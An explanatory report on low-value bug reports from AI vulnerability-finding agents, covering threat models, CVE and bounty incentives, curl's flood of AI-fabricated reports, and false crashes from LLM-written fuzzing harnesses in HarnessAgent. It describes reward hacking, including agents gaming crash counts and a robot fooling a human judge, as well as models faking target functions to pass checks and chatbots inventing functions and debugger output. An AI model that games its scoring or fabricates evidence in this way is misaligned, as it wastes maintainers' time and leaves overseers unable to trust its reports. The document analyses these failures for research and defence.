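# Trivial, unreachable and non-exploitable bug reports from AI vulnerability-finding agents

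## What counts as a vulnerability, and how findings are counted and rewarded

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something its developers meant to prevent, such as handing over another user's files or running the attacker's commands. For decades people have looked for vulnerabilities by reading code and by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs until one crashes it. Language-model agents, which can open files, run programs and act on the results, now do this work too. They can read a codebase, guess at a flaw, test the guess and write the report, with or without a person checking.

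The volume of bug reports has risen fast. HackenProof, a company that passes bug reports to cryptocurrency projects in return for rewards, received about 6,100 a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times the figure for December 2025, according to Ng (2026), in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*. Many of the new reports describe real and dangerous flaws, but many others do not. Willy Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, a patch to the Linux kernel's reporting guide, wrote that most reports sent to the kernel's security team describe ordinary bugs, which the senders mistook for vulnerabilities because they did not know what the kernel promises to protect.

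### Bugs, vulnerabilities and threat models

A bug is any behaviour of a program that its developers did not intend. A vulnerability is a bug that lets an attacker do something the software's threat model forbids. The threat model is a project's statement of which inputs and users it does not trust, and what it must protect from them. The CVE Program, which keeps the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, uses a similar definition. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability by its harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, or by its breach of a security policy, and behaviour with no security impact should not qualify.

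Whether a crash counts as a vulnerability depends on the project's threat model. The Linux kernel's developers promise that a user without special privileges cannot bring the machine down, so a bug that lets such a user crash it is a vulnerability. The maintainers of curl, a program and library for transferring data over the internet, mostly do not count it as a security problem when a malicious server crashes curl, reasoning that such a server can already stall the transfer or send endless data, and that applications have to cope with crashes anyway. Each position seems reasonable for its software, but neither can be worked out from the crash alone. This is probably much of what curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, meant in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) when he called AI great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context.

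### Four kinds of worthless finding

Consider an invented program, labelserver, that draws name badges. Anyone on the internet can send it a name and later collect an image of the badge. The owner controls it through a configuration file. Its threat model distrusts everything that arrives over the network and trusts the owner and the configuration file. It protects the server's memory, the customers' badges and the server's ability to keep running. Two functions handle the name:

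```c
int draw_text(const char *text, size_t n) {
    char line[64];
    memcpy(line, text, n);      /* callers guarantee n <= 63 */
    line[n] = '\0';
    return render(line);
}

int handle_name(const char *name) {
    size_t n = strlen(name);
    if (n > 63) return REJECTED;
    return draw_text(name, n);
}
```

Labelserver has one real vulnerability. It stores finished badges under consecutive numbers and doesn't check who is requesting them, so a stranger can try each number in turn and read every customer's name.

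A *false report* describes a flaw that does not exist, either because the code does not behave as the report says or because the behavior is documented. "A long name sent to handle_name overruns the 64-byte buffer" is false because the function rejects anything over 63 bytes before it calls draw_text. Reports of documented behavior are less obviously false. For example, people report to curl that a user can slip line-break characters into the data curl sends. The curl team rejects all such reports because it makes almost no claim that curl cleans its input. The most extreme false reports contain made-up functions and crashes. curl's maintainers began to receive many of these, and they call them AI slop.

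An *unreachable finding* is a fault that appears when someone calls the code directly but that no input in real use can trigger. For example, draw_text overruns its buffer when n is 5,000. A tester can show this by writing a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to a chosen function, and compiling it with a sanitizer, which adds checks that stop a program and report the error when it misuses memory. The resulting crash report is detailed and genuine, but no visitor to labelserver can cause the crash, because the only caller meets draw_text's precondition, a condition that a function relies on its callers to guarantee. A cautious owner might still add a second check in case a later caller violates the precondition.

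This is harder for libraries, because other people write the programs that call them. The curl team guarantees safety only when applications use the library as documented, and concedes that people can argue about what the documentation means.

A *non-exploitable finding* is a reachable bug that gives an attacker nothing they did not already have. Suppose a configuration line longer than 1,000 characters crashes labelserver at startup. Anyone can reproduce the crash on the real program without a harness. But the same file also sets the command that labelserver runs to print a badge, so anyone who can edit the file can already run any command they like. The kernel's developers exclude such bugs as requiring excess initial privileges, a category that includes anything done to the machine by the root user, who already has full control of it. The curl team also excludes attacks that begin by tricking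 someone into running a strange curl command, because the attacker could just as easily have tricked the victim into deleting their disk.

A *trivial finding* is a flaw that does negligible harm or needs a combination of settings nobody is likely to use. For example, if the owner of labelserver enables both an obsolete font format and the image cache, the unused bytes of one customer's badge reveal the width in pixels of the previous customer's badge. This crosses a boundary in the threat model, but it is hard to imagine anyone caring. The kernel's developers give a similar real case, in which an attacker builds a working keyboard emulator to recover 7 bytes of leftover memory.

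"Worthless" here means worthless as a vulnerability report. The kernel's developers still want to hear about many of these problems through the ordinary bug channels, and fix them where they reasonably can. The boundaries between the kinds of worthless report are blurred, especially for triviality, which is a matter of degree. Requiring a proof of concept, an input or program that demonstrates the reported behaviour when run, would not filter out every worthless report. For labelserver, it would expose the false report but would not rule out the other three.

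### From report to CVE number

A reporter normally sends a suspected vulnerability privately, often through HackerOne, a company that handles reports for software projects. Someone on the project then triages the report, deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and what to do with it. *Security Reporting* from Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript on servers, describes a handler who tests the problem against every supported version and looks for similar flaws nearby, while the team keeps the fixes private until the announcement. The curl team either confirms a report or rejects it with an explanation, and afterwards publishes all reports, valid or not. Stenberg estimates that assessing each issue takes hours to days. Better-written reports take longer to assess, while fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick.

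The team also rates severity. The usual measure is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns facts about a flaw into a number from 0 to 10, with 9.0 and above counting as critical. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page from the US National Vulnerability Database, warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". It also says that when a vulnerability is published without details, the database's staff assume the worst and score it 10.0. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the database, used to score every entry, even if the issuer of the CVE number had already scored it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that NIST stopped doing this routinely in April 2026. An entry's only score may now come from the issuer, which is often the software's maker. The curl team will not use CVSS and instead rates flaws Low, Medium, High or Critical by judgement.

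A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue. The CVE Program authorises organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to issue the numbers. Many CNAs are software makers that number flaws in their own products. A CNA should assign a number when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability within its scope and expects the flaw to become public. The organisation closest to the product gets the first opportunity to assign one. A CNA that cannot decide after a good-faith effort should "err on the side of assignment", so that people have a name for the problem when they discuss it. It can reject the entry later if there turns out to be no vulnerability.

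Stenberg objects to that lean towards assigning CVE numbers. In *a CVE dispute*, he argues that each number makes work for other people. Curl is installed in some thirty billion places, so every new entry sends security teams around the world to check and patch. The dispute was over a bug that made curl wrongly accept a hostname beginning with a dot, such as ".example.com", as matching a certificate for "*.example.com". Such a name is illegal in the internet's naming system, so an attack would need someone to add it to the victim's machine by hand, and also an impostor server holding the right certificate. The curl team fixed the bug in December 2025 and privately ranked it "lower than LOW". The reporter wanted a number anyway and appealed to MITRE, which adjudicates such disputes. The argument lasted more than four months, and MITRE asked the curl team for its reasons in February, May and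 June 2026 before ruling that the bug would not get a number.

A bug bounty pays an outside researcher for a vulnerability that the project accepts, usually with more money for more serious flaws. Stenberg says the purpose is to get people to spend time and energy searching. That made sense while searching took most of the effort. Payment also depends on the project's threat model. The 2025 text of the Node.js threat model ruled out a bounty for any flaw that assumes an attacker already controls something Node.js trusts, such as the operating system. Under a rule like that, labelserver's consecutive badge numbers would earn a bounty, but the configuration crash would not. Traditionally, a researcher whose report was rejected lost only the time spent on it. But Ng reports that in October 2026 Firedancer, which makes software for the Solana cryptocurrency network, began requiring researchers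 to destroy one Solana token for each report they want considered for a bounty.

### Where findings count, and for whom

Bug bounties are one of several systems in which a finding counts toward someone's total. In the table, "oracle" means the automatic test that decides whether a submitted finding counts.

| Where | What adds one | Who gains | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty payments | A report that the project accepts | The submitter | The project's triage team |
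| CVE credits | A published entry naming the finder | The submitter, or the tool's maker | The CNA |
| A vendor's published total | Whatever the vendor decides to count | The vendor | Often nobody outside the company |
| Benchmark scores | A submission that passes the oracle | The agent's developer | The oracle |
| Training rewards | An output that passes the oracle | Nobody directly; training makes similar outputs more likely | The oracle |

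CVE credits can go to software as well as to people. The record format's list of credit roles, as reproduced in lmodel's *Enum*, has separate entries for the finder, the reporter and the tool. Under the CVE Program's rules, each CVE number covers one flaw that developers can fix independently, and products that share the vulnerable code share the number. A vendor tallying raw findings has no such rule to follow and can count one flaw several times. Tarreau writes that several researchers tend to report the same AI-assisted find to the kernel's team at once, often on the same day.

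IBTimes Australia's *Patchpocalypse* (2026) repeats a Yahoo Finance calculation that the US vulnerability database took in nearly 17,500 new flaws in October 2026, about four times as many as a year earlier. The increase is decent evidence of more reporting but much weaker evidence of more danger, because a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is supposed to assign a CVE ID even when it doubts that a flaw counts as a vulnerability.

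Three parties may be chasing these totals, for different reasons. The human submitter wants money, credit or a reputation. Node.js, for example, admits reporters to its HackerOne programme partly on a score for their past reports, and that score belongs to the person, whatever tool wrote the text. A company that sells a scanner or a model wants a number to announce. The agent gets no money or credit, so it pursues a high count only if its developers trained it to or the person running it set that as the goal.

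A bad report shows reward hacking by an agent only if someone scored that agent on its reports. Otherwise, simpler explanations are enough. The model may have made a mistake, or a user may have asked for vulnerabilities and sent on the list unread because it might earn a bounty. In the second case, the user is gaming an incentive. The report will look much the same in all these cases, so identifying reward hacking requires knowing how the agent was trained and scored.

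### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts from machine-learning research, distinguishes cases where the reward is wrong from cases where the environment is flawed. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a well-run race. Their agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, catching fire and hitting other boats. It scored 20% above human players on average but never finished the course. In other cases the reward is reasonable, but a glitch or omission in the environment lets the agent skip the task.

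Both faults are easy to build into bug finding. Suppose a laboratory trains an agent on labelserver and gives it a point for every distinct sanitizer crash. The agent can earn a point by writing a harness that calls draw_text with absurd lengths. Like the boat, it has broken no rule, and the remedy is to change what earns points. A far better reward would give the point only when the agent produces the text of another customer's badge. But if the badge is also in a readable file on the test machine, the agent can open the file, so the laboratory also needs to lock the machine down.

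Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the two fuzzy, and harnesses are a good example. A laboratory could stop the draw_text trick by changing the reward to count only crashes triggered over the network, or by changing the environment so that the agent can't write harnesses at all.

The problem remains if a human judge replaces the oracle. Dharna and colleagues recount another experiment in which people watched a robot hand through a single camera and judged whether it had grasped an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera. If developers rewarded a bug-finding agent whenever a human reader accepted its report, training would favour writing persuasively as well as finding real flaws.

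### Why honest detectors also produce mostly false findings

None of this is needed to explain a pile of bad reports. Vulnerable functions are rare, and that is enough. Take a codebase of 10,000 functions, 10 of them vulnerable, and a detector that catches 90% of the vulnerable ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- true findings: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- false findings: 0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

Of 109 findings, 9 are real. If someone submits them all, the confirmed rate (the share of submitted reports that maintainers accept as vulnerabilities) is about 8%. The detector is good by most standards, and it produces this rate without exploiting the way findings are scored.

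Even a detector that found all 10 real flaws would have a confirmed rate of only 9%. Cutting the rate of wrong flags from 1% to 0.1% would raise the original detector's confirmed rate to 47%. The confirmed rate also depends on the condition of the code. If only one of the 10,000 functions were vulnerable, the original detector's rate would drop below 1%. The same tool will therefore look worse on a carefully audited project than on a neglected one, which makes confirmed rates from different projects hard to compare.

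If each report took three hours to triage, a modest figure next to Stenberg's hours to days, maintainers would spend 327 hours on the 109 reports, or about 36 hours for each real vulnerability. If reports are free to send, the submitter can collect nine bounties by sending all 109, and checking them first only takes extra time. With a charge per report, like Firedancer's, sending them all loses money once the charge exceeds about a twelfth of the average bounty. Deducting points for wrong submissions, as the US military research agency DARPA did in its AI Cyber Challenge, similarly discourages an automated system from submitting findings it hasn't checked.

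## Invented vulnerabilities in curl's bug bounty, 2024 to 2026

From 2019 to January 2026, anyone with a HackerOne account could report a suspected vulnerability to the curl team, with no charge if the report was wrong. If the team confirmed the vulnerability, the reporter earned $500 for a low-severity flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, according to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of Stenberg's talk at the FOSDEM conference. Stenberg told the audience that every report arrived labelled critical because of the top prize.

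For years Stenberg thought the bug bounty worked. He wrote in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* that by January 2024 the curl team had received 415 reports and paid over $70,000. It had confirmed 64 reports (15%) as vulnerabilities and classed another 77 as ordinary bugs or something similar. The other 274, about two thirds, were neither, and AI had little to do with that yet. Many came from people Stenberg called "luck seekers", who searched the code for suspicious patterns and reported whatever they found. He didn't mind them much, because their reports were quick to spot and discard.

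### Convincing reports take longer to reject

AI-written reports were harder to dismiss. On 28 December 2023 a user with a decent record on HackerOne reported a buffer overflow in curl's code for WebSocket, a protocol that keeps a two-way connection open. The report was in good English and included a proposed fix. Stenberg read the code three times, found nothing, and after nineteen minutes asked where exactly the overflow was. The user's replies contained more invented details, and he closed the report that afternoon. The WebSocket code was still experimental and the bounty did not cover it, so even a correct report would have earned nothing.

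Other projects had the same trouble. Seth Larson, who triages security reports for several open-source projects, complained about it in December 2024. *Slop security reports for open source* (Larson, 2024) attributes the trend to language models, spurious scanner results or reporters who don't think critically. ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* reports that he also thought the full extent of the problem was hard to see, because the reports are scattered over thousands of projects, whose maintainers feel they should not discuss security reports in public.

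Larson wanted platforms to take public credit away from abusive reporters, restrict new accounts, and let maintainers publish bad reports without creating a vulnerability record. He advised maintainers to put as much effort into a reply as the reporter had put into the report, meaning almost none. This advice is sensible for obviously bad reports but much harder to follow for one like the WebSocket report, where Stenberg had to read the code to tell how much effort the report deserved.

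### One fabricated report, piece by piece

On 4 May 2025, the HackerOne user evilginx claimed in *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (2025) that a malicious web server could corrupt curl's memory. HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's main protocol, carries several streams of data over one connection. The server would send curl data marking stream 3 as dependent on stream 7 and stream 7 as dependent on stream 3, and curl 8.13.0 would supposedly follow the loop until it crashed. The curl team would probably dismiss a report that a server could only crash curl, but evilginx also claimed that the flaw might let the server run its own commands on the victim's machine, which would be a serious vulnerability.

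The report included a modification to an existing server program, a script for the attack, instructions for running both, debugger output, a rule for detecting the attack and advice on preventing it. Each piece takes a different kind of work to refute. Stenberg used to have to ask reporters for more information, but this report gave him more than he needed. He later told the FOSDEM audience that he had wasted "far too much time" on it. In the slides for that talk, *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, Stenberg (2026) wrote, "Nothing in this report is real".

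evilginx placed the crash in a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`, which does not exist. A maintainer can search curl's source for the name in seconds, but finding nothing does not prove the report false. The first part of the name belongs to ngtcp2, a separate library that curl can use for HTTP/3 connections, so the maintainer has to search there too. An honest reporter might also have garbled the name of a real function, so a careful maintainer would read whatever code does handle stream priorities. Someone who knows the protocol well could reject the report faster, because dependencies between streams were part of HTTP/2 and are not in the final HTTP/3 standard.

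The debugger session in evilginx's report was made up. It listed commands for gdb, a tool that runs a program, pauses it and displays its internal state. The result given after them was a segmentation fault (the operating system stopping a program that touched memory it had no right to) at an exact address inside the function. A language model can write such a transcript as easily as it writes the introduction. The heading "Expected Output" was a small clue, because the output of a session that has already been run is known, not expected. The maintainer can check by entering the same commands. If the function to pause at does not exist, gdb prints a message that it is not defined. But gdb can print the same message for a function in a library the program has not loaded yet, so the maintainer also has to run the program.

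evilginx wrote that after the crash, one of the processor's registers (small storage slots) held `0x4141414141414141`. In the standard character code, 41 stands for the letter A, and the attack script sends curl long runs of As. If the value were genuine, data from the server would have ended up where it could control what the program does. This is a textbook sign of an exploitable memory flaw, and it appears in many genuine write-ups that a model will have been trained on. A maintainer can't check the value without reproducing the crash.

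Checking the claimed crash takes the most work, because the maintainer needs a copy of curl built with HTTP/3 support and a server that misbehaves as described. evilginx supplied the server modification as a patch, a file listing lines to add to existing code. The patch's header gives the number of new lines as nine, but only five follow, so the standard tool would reject it as corrupt. The attack script opens 50 streams, although a comment above the loop gives the number as 100. A maintainer who notices these faults can reject the report, or repair the files by hand in case the bug is real. If the repaired attack still does nothing, the reporter can say that the maintainer used a different build. Repeated runs without a crash don't quite disprove the claim, so the maintainer ends up reading the code anyway.

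A rule requiring a proof of concept would not have stopped this report, since evilginx attached one and somebody had to run it. An automatic check that ran the files and looked for a crash would have rejected the report without taking Stenberg's time, but it would also have rejected a genuine finding with a broken script.

The curl team closed the report as "not applicable". Within days it brought in rules that required every reporter to declare whether they had used AI, and said it would instantly ban anyone who sent AI slop. Heise's *cURL maintainer* traced the rules to a report about a function that does not exist in curl, very likely this one. In the announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), Stenberg said the team had not yet seen a single valid security report made with AI help. Brockmeier writes that the declaration worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting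 they had used AI. Banned reporters could open a new account the next day.

People asked a chatbot for a vulnerability, pasted the answer into HackerOne, and pasted the curl team's questions back into the chatbot. The bounty may have distorted these people's behaviour, but nothing suggests that anyone had trained an agent on curl's payouts.

### How the confirmed rate fell

By July 2025 the bounty had paid over $90,000 for 81 vulnerabilities, but the recent reports were much worse. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 5% of submissions so far that year were genuine and about 20% were AI slop. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) gives his estimate for all of 2025 as fewer than 5% genuine. He puts the share of genuine reports in 2024 at around 15 to 16%.

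In one of his weekly emails, *[Daniel's week] January 2, 2026*, Stenberg counted 181 reports in 2025, up from 86 in 2024. Most of the increase came in the second half of 2025. At the two reports a week he described in July, the first half would have brought about 55, which leaves about 125 for the second half, or nearly five a week.

Going by the July figures, fabricated reports cannot explain all of the fall in the confirmed rate. Of every 100 reports, 5 were genuine and 20 were AI slop, so removing the slop would raise the confirmed rate only from 5% to about 6% (5 in 80). The other 75 reports also failed, for reasons the figures do not break down. Stenberg mentions a growing amount of "human slop", which he often suspected of being AI output with the obvious signs removed. In his slides of February 2026 he put slop at 30 to 70% of submissions and said the "exact rate is hard to assess".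 Removing it would have raised the confirmed rate to 7% if the lower figure is right, or back to about 17% if the higher one is. Fabrication could therefore explain anywhere from almost none of the fall to all of it.

*AI slop security reports submitted to curl* (bagder, 2025; bagder is Stenberg's username) is a public list of the clearest cases. By late November 2025 it had 36 entries, the earliest from autumn 2023. That is equivalent to about 13% of the 267 reports from 2024 and 2025, although the list leaves out reports that were merely suspicious. Unlike evilginx's invented report, one entry describes a real and intended feature, curl's ability to read local files through addresses beginning with `file://`.

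The number of real vulnerabilities reported through HackerOne probably fell as well. At a rate of 15 to 16%, about 13 of the 86 reports in 2024 were real. The same number among the 181 reports in 2025 would have been 7%, and Stenberg's estimate is lower than that. One possible reason is that some good reports went elsewhere. In *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, Stenberg wrote that HackerOne had produced twelve submissions that week and no confirmed vulnerability, while a stream of good reports had arrived, some of them by email. The confirmed rate on HackerOne covers only reports sent there, so it may have made curl's reporters as a whole look worse than they were.

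A team of seven handled the reports, and most of them did not work on curl full time. Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four of them for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. Since one report in twenty was genuine, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours per vulnerability. The average payout was about $1,100, so a sender who assumed their reports were as good as everyone else's could expect about $55 for each, in return for a few minutes with a chatbot. Reports that a chatbot had invented earned nothing, but these senders had not checked which ones those were.

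### The end of the rewards

In the second week of January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, bringing the total since New Year to twenty. Some of the seven described real bugs, which took a good while to deal with, but none was a vulnerability, Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*. On 26 January he announced the bug bounty's closure on curl's mailing list, in *The curl bug-bounty ends on January 31, 2026*.

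In its official notice, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the team said the bounty gave people too strong a reason to "find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". Stenberg's view of the reporters was kinder but less consistent. In July he had written that many seemed to believe they were helping. In January he publicly ridiculed one of them, then had a long discussion with that person. Afterwards, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026), he described such people as often just ordinary, misled humans who might learn from it.

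Which description is right matters because removing the rewards should stop people who invent problems for money, but people who believe a chatbot has found a dangerous flaw would still have reason to report it. Stenberg had recognized this in July, when he warned that removing the rewards might not stop the flood of reports.

On 1 February the curl team stopped paying rewards and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, which hosts curl's code. On 4 February Stenberg posted that ending the bounty "may not make much difference", but by the time he wrote *curl security moves again* (2026), the inflow of reports had "dried out substantially". He did not know why. Perhaps the money had mattered, or perhaps the people he called "sloptimists" had not yet found the new reporting site.

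GitHub did not suit the team because it emailed the full text of each confidential report and gave the team no way to publish rejected reports or label them as slop for later statistics. From 1 March, curl took reports through HackerOne again, still without paying for them.

### The same rate from far more reports

In a late April post, *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Almost every report now showed signs of AI use, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. The share confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to around 15 to 16%, and more of the rest were ordinary bugs than before.

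By late May the team was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary*. A confirmed rate of 15% would have produced about 13 vulnerabilities in 2024 and would produce between 50 and 70 in a year at the new pace. This is consistent with the team's own figures. It had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for a single release, a record for the project, and Stenberg expected at least sixty over the year. They were unlikely to be severe. Stenberg noted that every flaw found in the last few years had been rated low or medium, and that the last one rated high dated from October 2023.

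The team's workload also went up after the bounty ended. Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his time on the queue and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

### Did removing the money do it?

Within a few weeks, curl stopped paying bounties and moved to another platform and back, and the AI tools available to reporters improved.

| Period | Rewards | Platform | What arrived |
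|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to end of 2023 | Yes | HackerOne | 415 reports, 15% confirmed |
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | 181 reports, under 5% confirmed |
| 1 to 16 January 2026 | Yes | HackerOne | 20 reports |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | Far fewer reports by the end of the month |
| March and April 2026 | No | HackerOne | Twice the 2025 rate, about 15 to 16% confirmed, little slop |

The change of platform is the easiest explanation to rule out. Moving to GitHub may explain why February was quiet, but the team was back on HackerOne by March and the slop did not return. In a LinkedIn post quoted by the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen, Stenberg wrote that HackerOne had done "basically nothing new" to account for the change, and he credited better tools.

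Stenberg's best evidence is that other projects saw the same change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer quoted in Willison (2026), said that AI slop had given way to real reports across open source around the start of March. Stenberg dates the change at curl to the same month. When he asked on the social network Mastodon, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark, said they had seen it too. As he acknowledged, the poll was unscientific. It reached people who follow him, he published no figures from their projects, and his summary doesn't separate projects that paid for reports from those that didn't. Even so, a change seen across so many projects is hard to explain by something peculiar to curl, such as its decision to stop paying for reports.

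AI tools also began to improve before the bounty ended. In May 2025 Stenberg had yet to see a valid report made with AI. By 13 December all three vulnerabilities awaiting publication had come from AI-powered tools, as he noted in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*. The curl team was also working with Aisle and ZeroPath, companies that make AI code analysers, and by February 2026 it had fixed over 100 bugs found by such tools. So curl was receiving both good AI findings and AI slop while the bounty was still running. Probably a few skilled people had good tools in 2025 and many more had a chatbot. Strong tools became easier to get in early 2026. Axios reported in March that Anthropic's new Opus 4.6 model had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries in initial testing.

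The mechanism is also plausible, because an agent that can compile curl and run its own attack will often find, before anyone writes to the curl team, that the crash doesn't happen. If evilginx had used such an agent, the agent could have found within minutes that the function did not exist. But reporters rarely tell the team which tool they used, so this explanation is inferred from how the reports read and how many turn out to be valid.

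The evidence on whether money drives slop is mixed. Projects that pay nothing can receive it too. Brockmeier writes that an audience member at FOSDEM described a project that had never offered a bounty and had seen such reports rise by 600%. People may want their names on a CVE entry, believe they are helping, or not check whether a project pays. On the other hand, some programmes that kept paying continued to struggle after the tools improved. Google has since paused its open-source bounty, blaming a rise in automated submissions that were mostly invalid, and Firedancer began charging for bounty submissions in October. Invalid reports are not always fabricated, though, so a bounty might keep attracting unreachable or trivial findings long after the tools have stopped inventing functions.

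This evidence doesn't show how much ending the rewards affected fabrication. Measuring that would require monthly counts of fabricated reports from a similar project that kept paying through the spring of 2026. If fabricated reports disappeared there in March too, the money made little difference, but if they continued, curl's decision deserves much of the credit. Curl could also test this by restoring the rewards, but it has little reason to, since it already receives more than one report a day without paying.

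Stenberg had worried that ending the bounty would drive away skilled professionals, and some may have left, but curl now gets far more reports of real vulnerabilities than it did when it paid for them. In 2026, at least, curl did not need to offer money to get people to search its code, though the reporters may well be rewarded in other ways, such as a CVE credit, a salary or publicity for a product.

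This comparison will be difficult to extend past May 2026. Besides adopting a new disclosure policy in October, the curl team has gradually been raising its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, Stenberg explains, and now rejects more issues as too unlikely or ridiculous. The same reports would have a lower confirmed rate under the new standard than they did in April.

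## HarnessAgent: crashes that only a generated test program can cause

Anyone who runs a generated harness can see the crash happen, so these crashes are much harder to dismiss than the one evilginx reported to curl, which never happened. But the mistake may be in the harness, which is itself a program, and increasingly one that a language model wrote.

### Why a crash in a harness is weak evidence

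A fuzzer produces strings of bytes, and the harness converts them into the arguments a function expects, such as the pointer and length that labelserver's draw_text takes. Top-down fuzzing sends the bytes through the program's normal inputs, such as a network connection or a file. A crash found this way is usually a real bug, but random input seldom gets past the early checks to deeper code. In bottom-up fuzzing, the harness calls an inner function directly. Amusuo, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *FalseCrashReducer* that this exercises code that top-down fuzzing rarely reaches, but also triggers crashes that could never arise in real use.

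A bottom-up harness for draw_text is short:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    draw_text((const char *)data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer runs this function over and over with different bytes. Once it tries 200 of them, AddressSanitizer, a widely used sanitizer for C, stops the program and prints something like this:

```
ERROR: AddressSanitizer: stack-buffer-overflow
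WRITE of size 200
    #0 __asan_memcpy
    #1 draw_text                 badge.c:3
    #2 LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput    fuzz_draw_text.c:2
```

Everything in this output is true. The function wrote 200 bytes into a 64-byte buffer, and the fuzzer chose both the bytes and the length. Someone could honestly describe this to labelserver's owner as a memory overflow with attacker-controlled length and content, which sounds critical. The numbered lines list the functions that were running at the time, innermost first. In the real server, the line directly below draw_text would be handle_name, which checks the length, but here it is the harness.

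Real cases are harder to spot. Amusuo and colleagues give one from LibRaw, a library that reads camera images. Its function crxDecodePlane requires its first argument to point to a complete description of an image, which other LibRaw functions normally build. A generated harness passed it up to 2,048 random bytes instead. The function doesn't check its input, so it could read past the end of the bytes or treat some of them as a memory address.

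A harness can cause a false crash even if it calls only public functions. *FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for the video library libaom that calls the public encoding function with arguments of the right types. The harness lets the fuzzer pick one of two image formats but always allocates memory for the smaller one. When the fuzzer picks the larger, the encoder reads past the end of a buffer. The sanitizer's stack trace lists six libaom functions before the harness, so the crash looks like an arithmetic mistake deep inside the encoder. PromeFuzz, an earlier system that uses a language model to judge crashes from stack traces and summaries of the functions involved, classified this crash as a bug in libaom.

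### HarnessAgent's 58 crashes

*Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents HarnessAgent, which is designed to write harnesses for almost any C or C++ function. A language model receives the target function and seven search tools that let it look up definitions, find the function's callers or list functions that set up and clean up a data structure. The model writes a harness, and HarnessAgent compiles it in place of one of the project's existing harnesses. If compilation fails, HarnessAgent works out whether the build settings or the harness caused the failure, and sends errors in the harness back to the model.

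HarnessAgent then accepts the harness only if it calls the real target function, runs for 60 seconds without crashing and reaches new code as the fuzzer varies the input. It treats any crash within those 60 seconds as the harness's fault. This should remove many of the crudest false crashes, along with any real bug shallow enough to appear within a minute.

Yang and colleagues added the requirement to call the real function because models sometimes wrote a fake one with the same name and called that instead. When the models had little information about the project, DeepSeek V3.2 did this in 24 of its 61 passing harnesses and GPT-5-Mini in 10 of 56. These harnesses were useless even though they passed every test. Yang and colleagues blame missing information, and nothing suggests that anyone had trained the models on these tests, although the outcome looks like reward hacking. Showing the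 models how the project uses the target function reduced the number of fakes from 10 to 5 for GPT-5-Mini, but only from 24 to 23 for DeepSeek. The new check compares only the target's name, so it would miss a made-up helper function that prepares the target's input wrongly, which can cause a false crash.

Yang and colleagues ran HarnessAgent on 11 widely used libraries containing 18,549 functions. A language model scored the functions for relevance to security and selected 2,261, with a limit of 300 per library. HarnessAgent produced working harnesses for 1,854 of them, and the team fuzzed each harness for an hour. They counted 15 real bugs and 43 false crashes, so 74% of the crashes were false.

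If each crash came from a different harness, about 2.3% of harnesses caused a false crash and about 0.8% found a real bug. False crashes were rare but real bugs were rarer, as with the hypothetical detector that wrongly flagged 1% of functions. The results varied a lot between libraries. The libtiff harnesses caused eleven false crashes and found one real bug, while the libpcap harnesses caused nine false crashes and found no real bugs. The harnesses for liblouis, a braille translation library, caused one false crash and found four real bugs.

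Yang and colleagues attribute the false crashes to three main causes but don't say how many crashes each explains. Sometimes the harness called an internal function before the library was in the state the function relies on, which is like drawing a badge in labelserver before loading a font. Sometimes it mismanaged memory, for instance by freeing an object the library was still using. Sometimes it passed bad arguments, such as the wrong buffer size, which is the mistake in the draw_text harness. All of these break preconditions. A C compiler checks that a length is a number but not that it is correct, so programmers leave many preconditions in comments or documentation, or never write them down.

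In an earlier test on 243 functions, 5 to 10% of the harnesses from each system crashed during an hour of fuzzing. Yang and colleagues examined these crashes by hand and found that flawed harnesses had caused all of them. HarnessAgent's harnesses crashed at about the same rate as those from simpler systems. Its search tools therefore helped it write more working harnesses but did not make false crashes noticeably rarer. Its main score, the share of functions for which it produces a passing harness, is not affected by crashes after the first minute.

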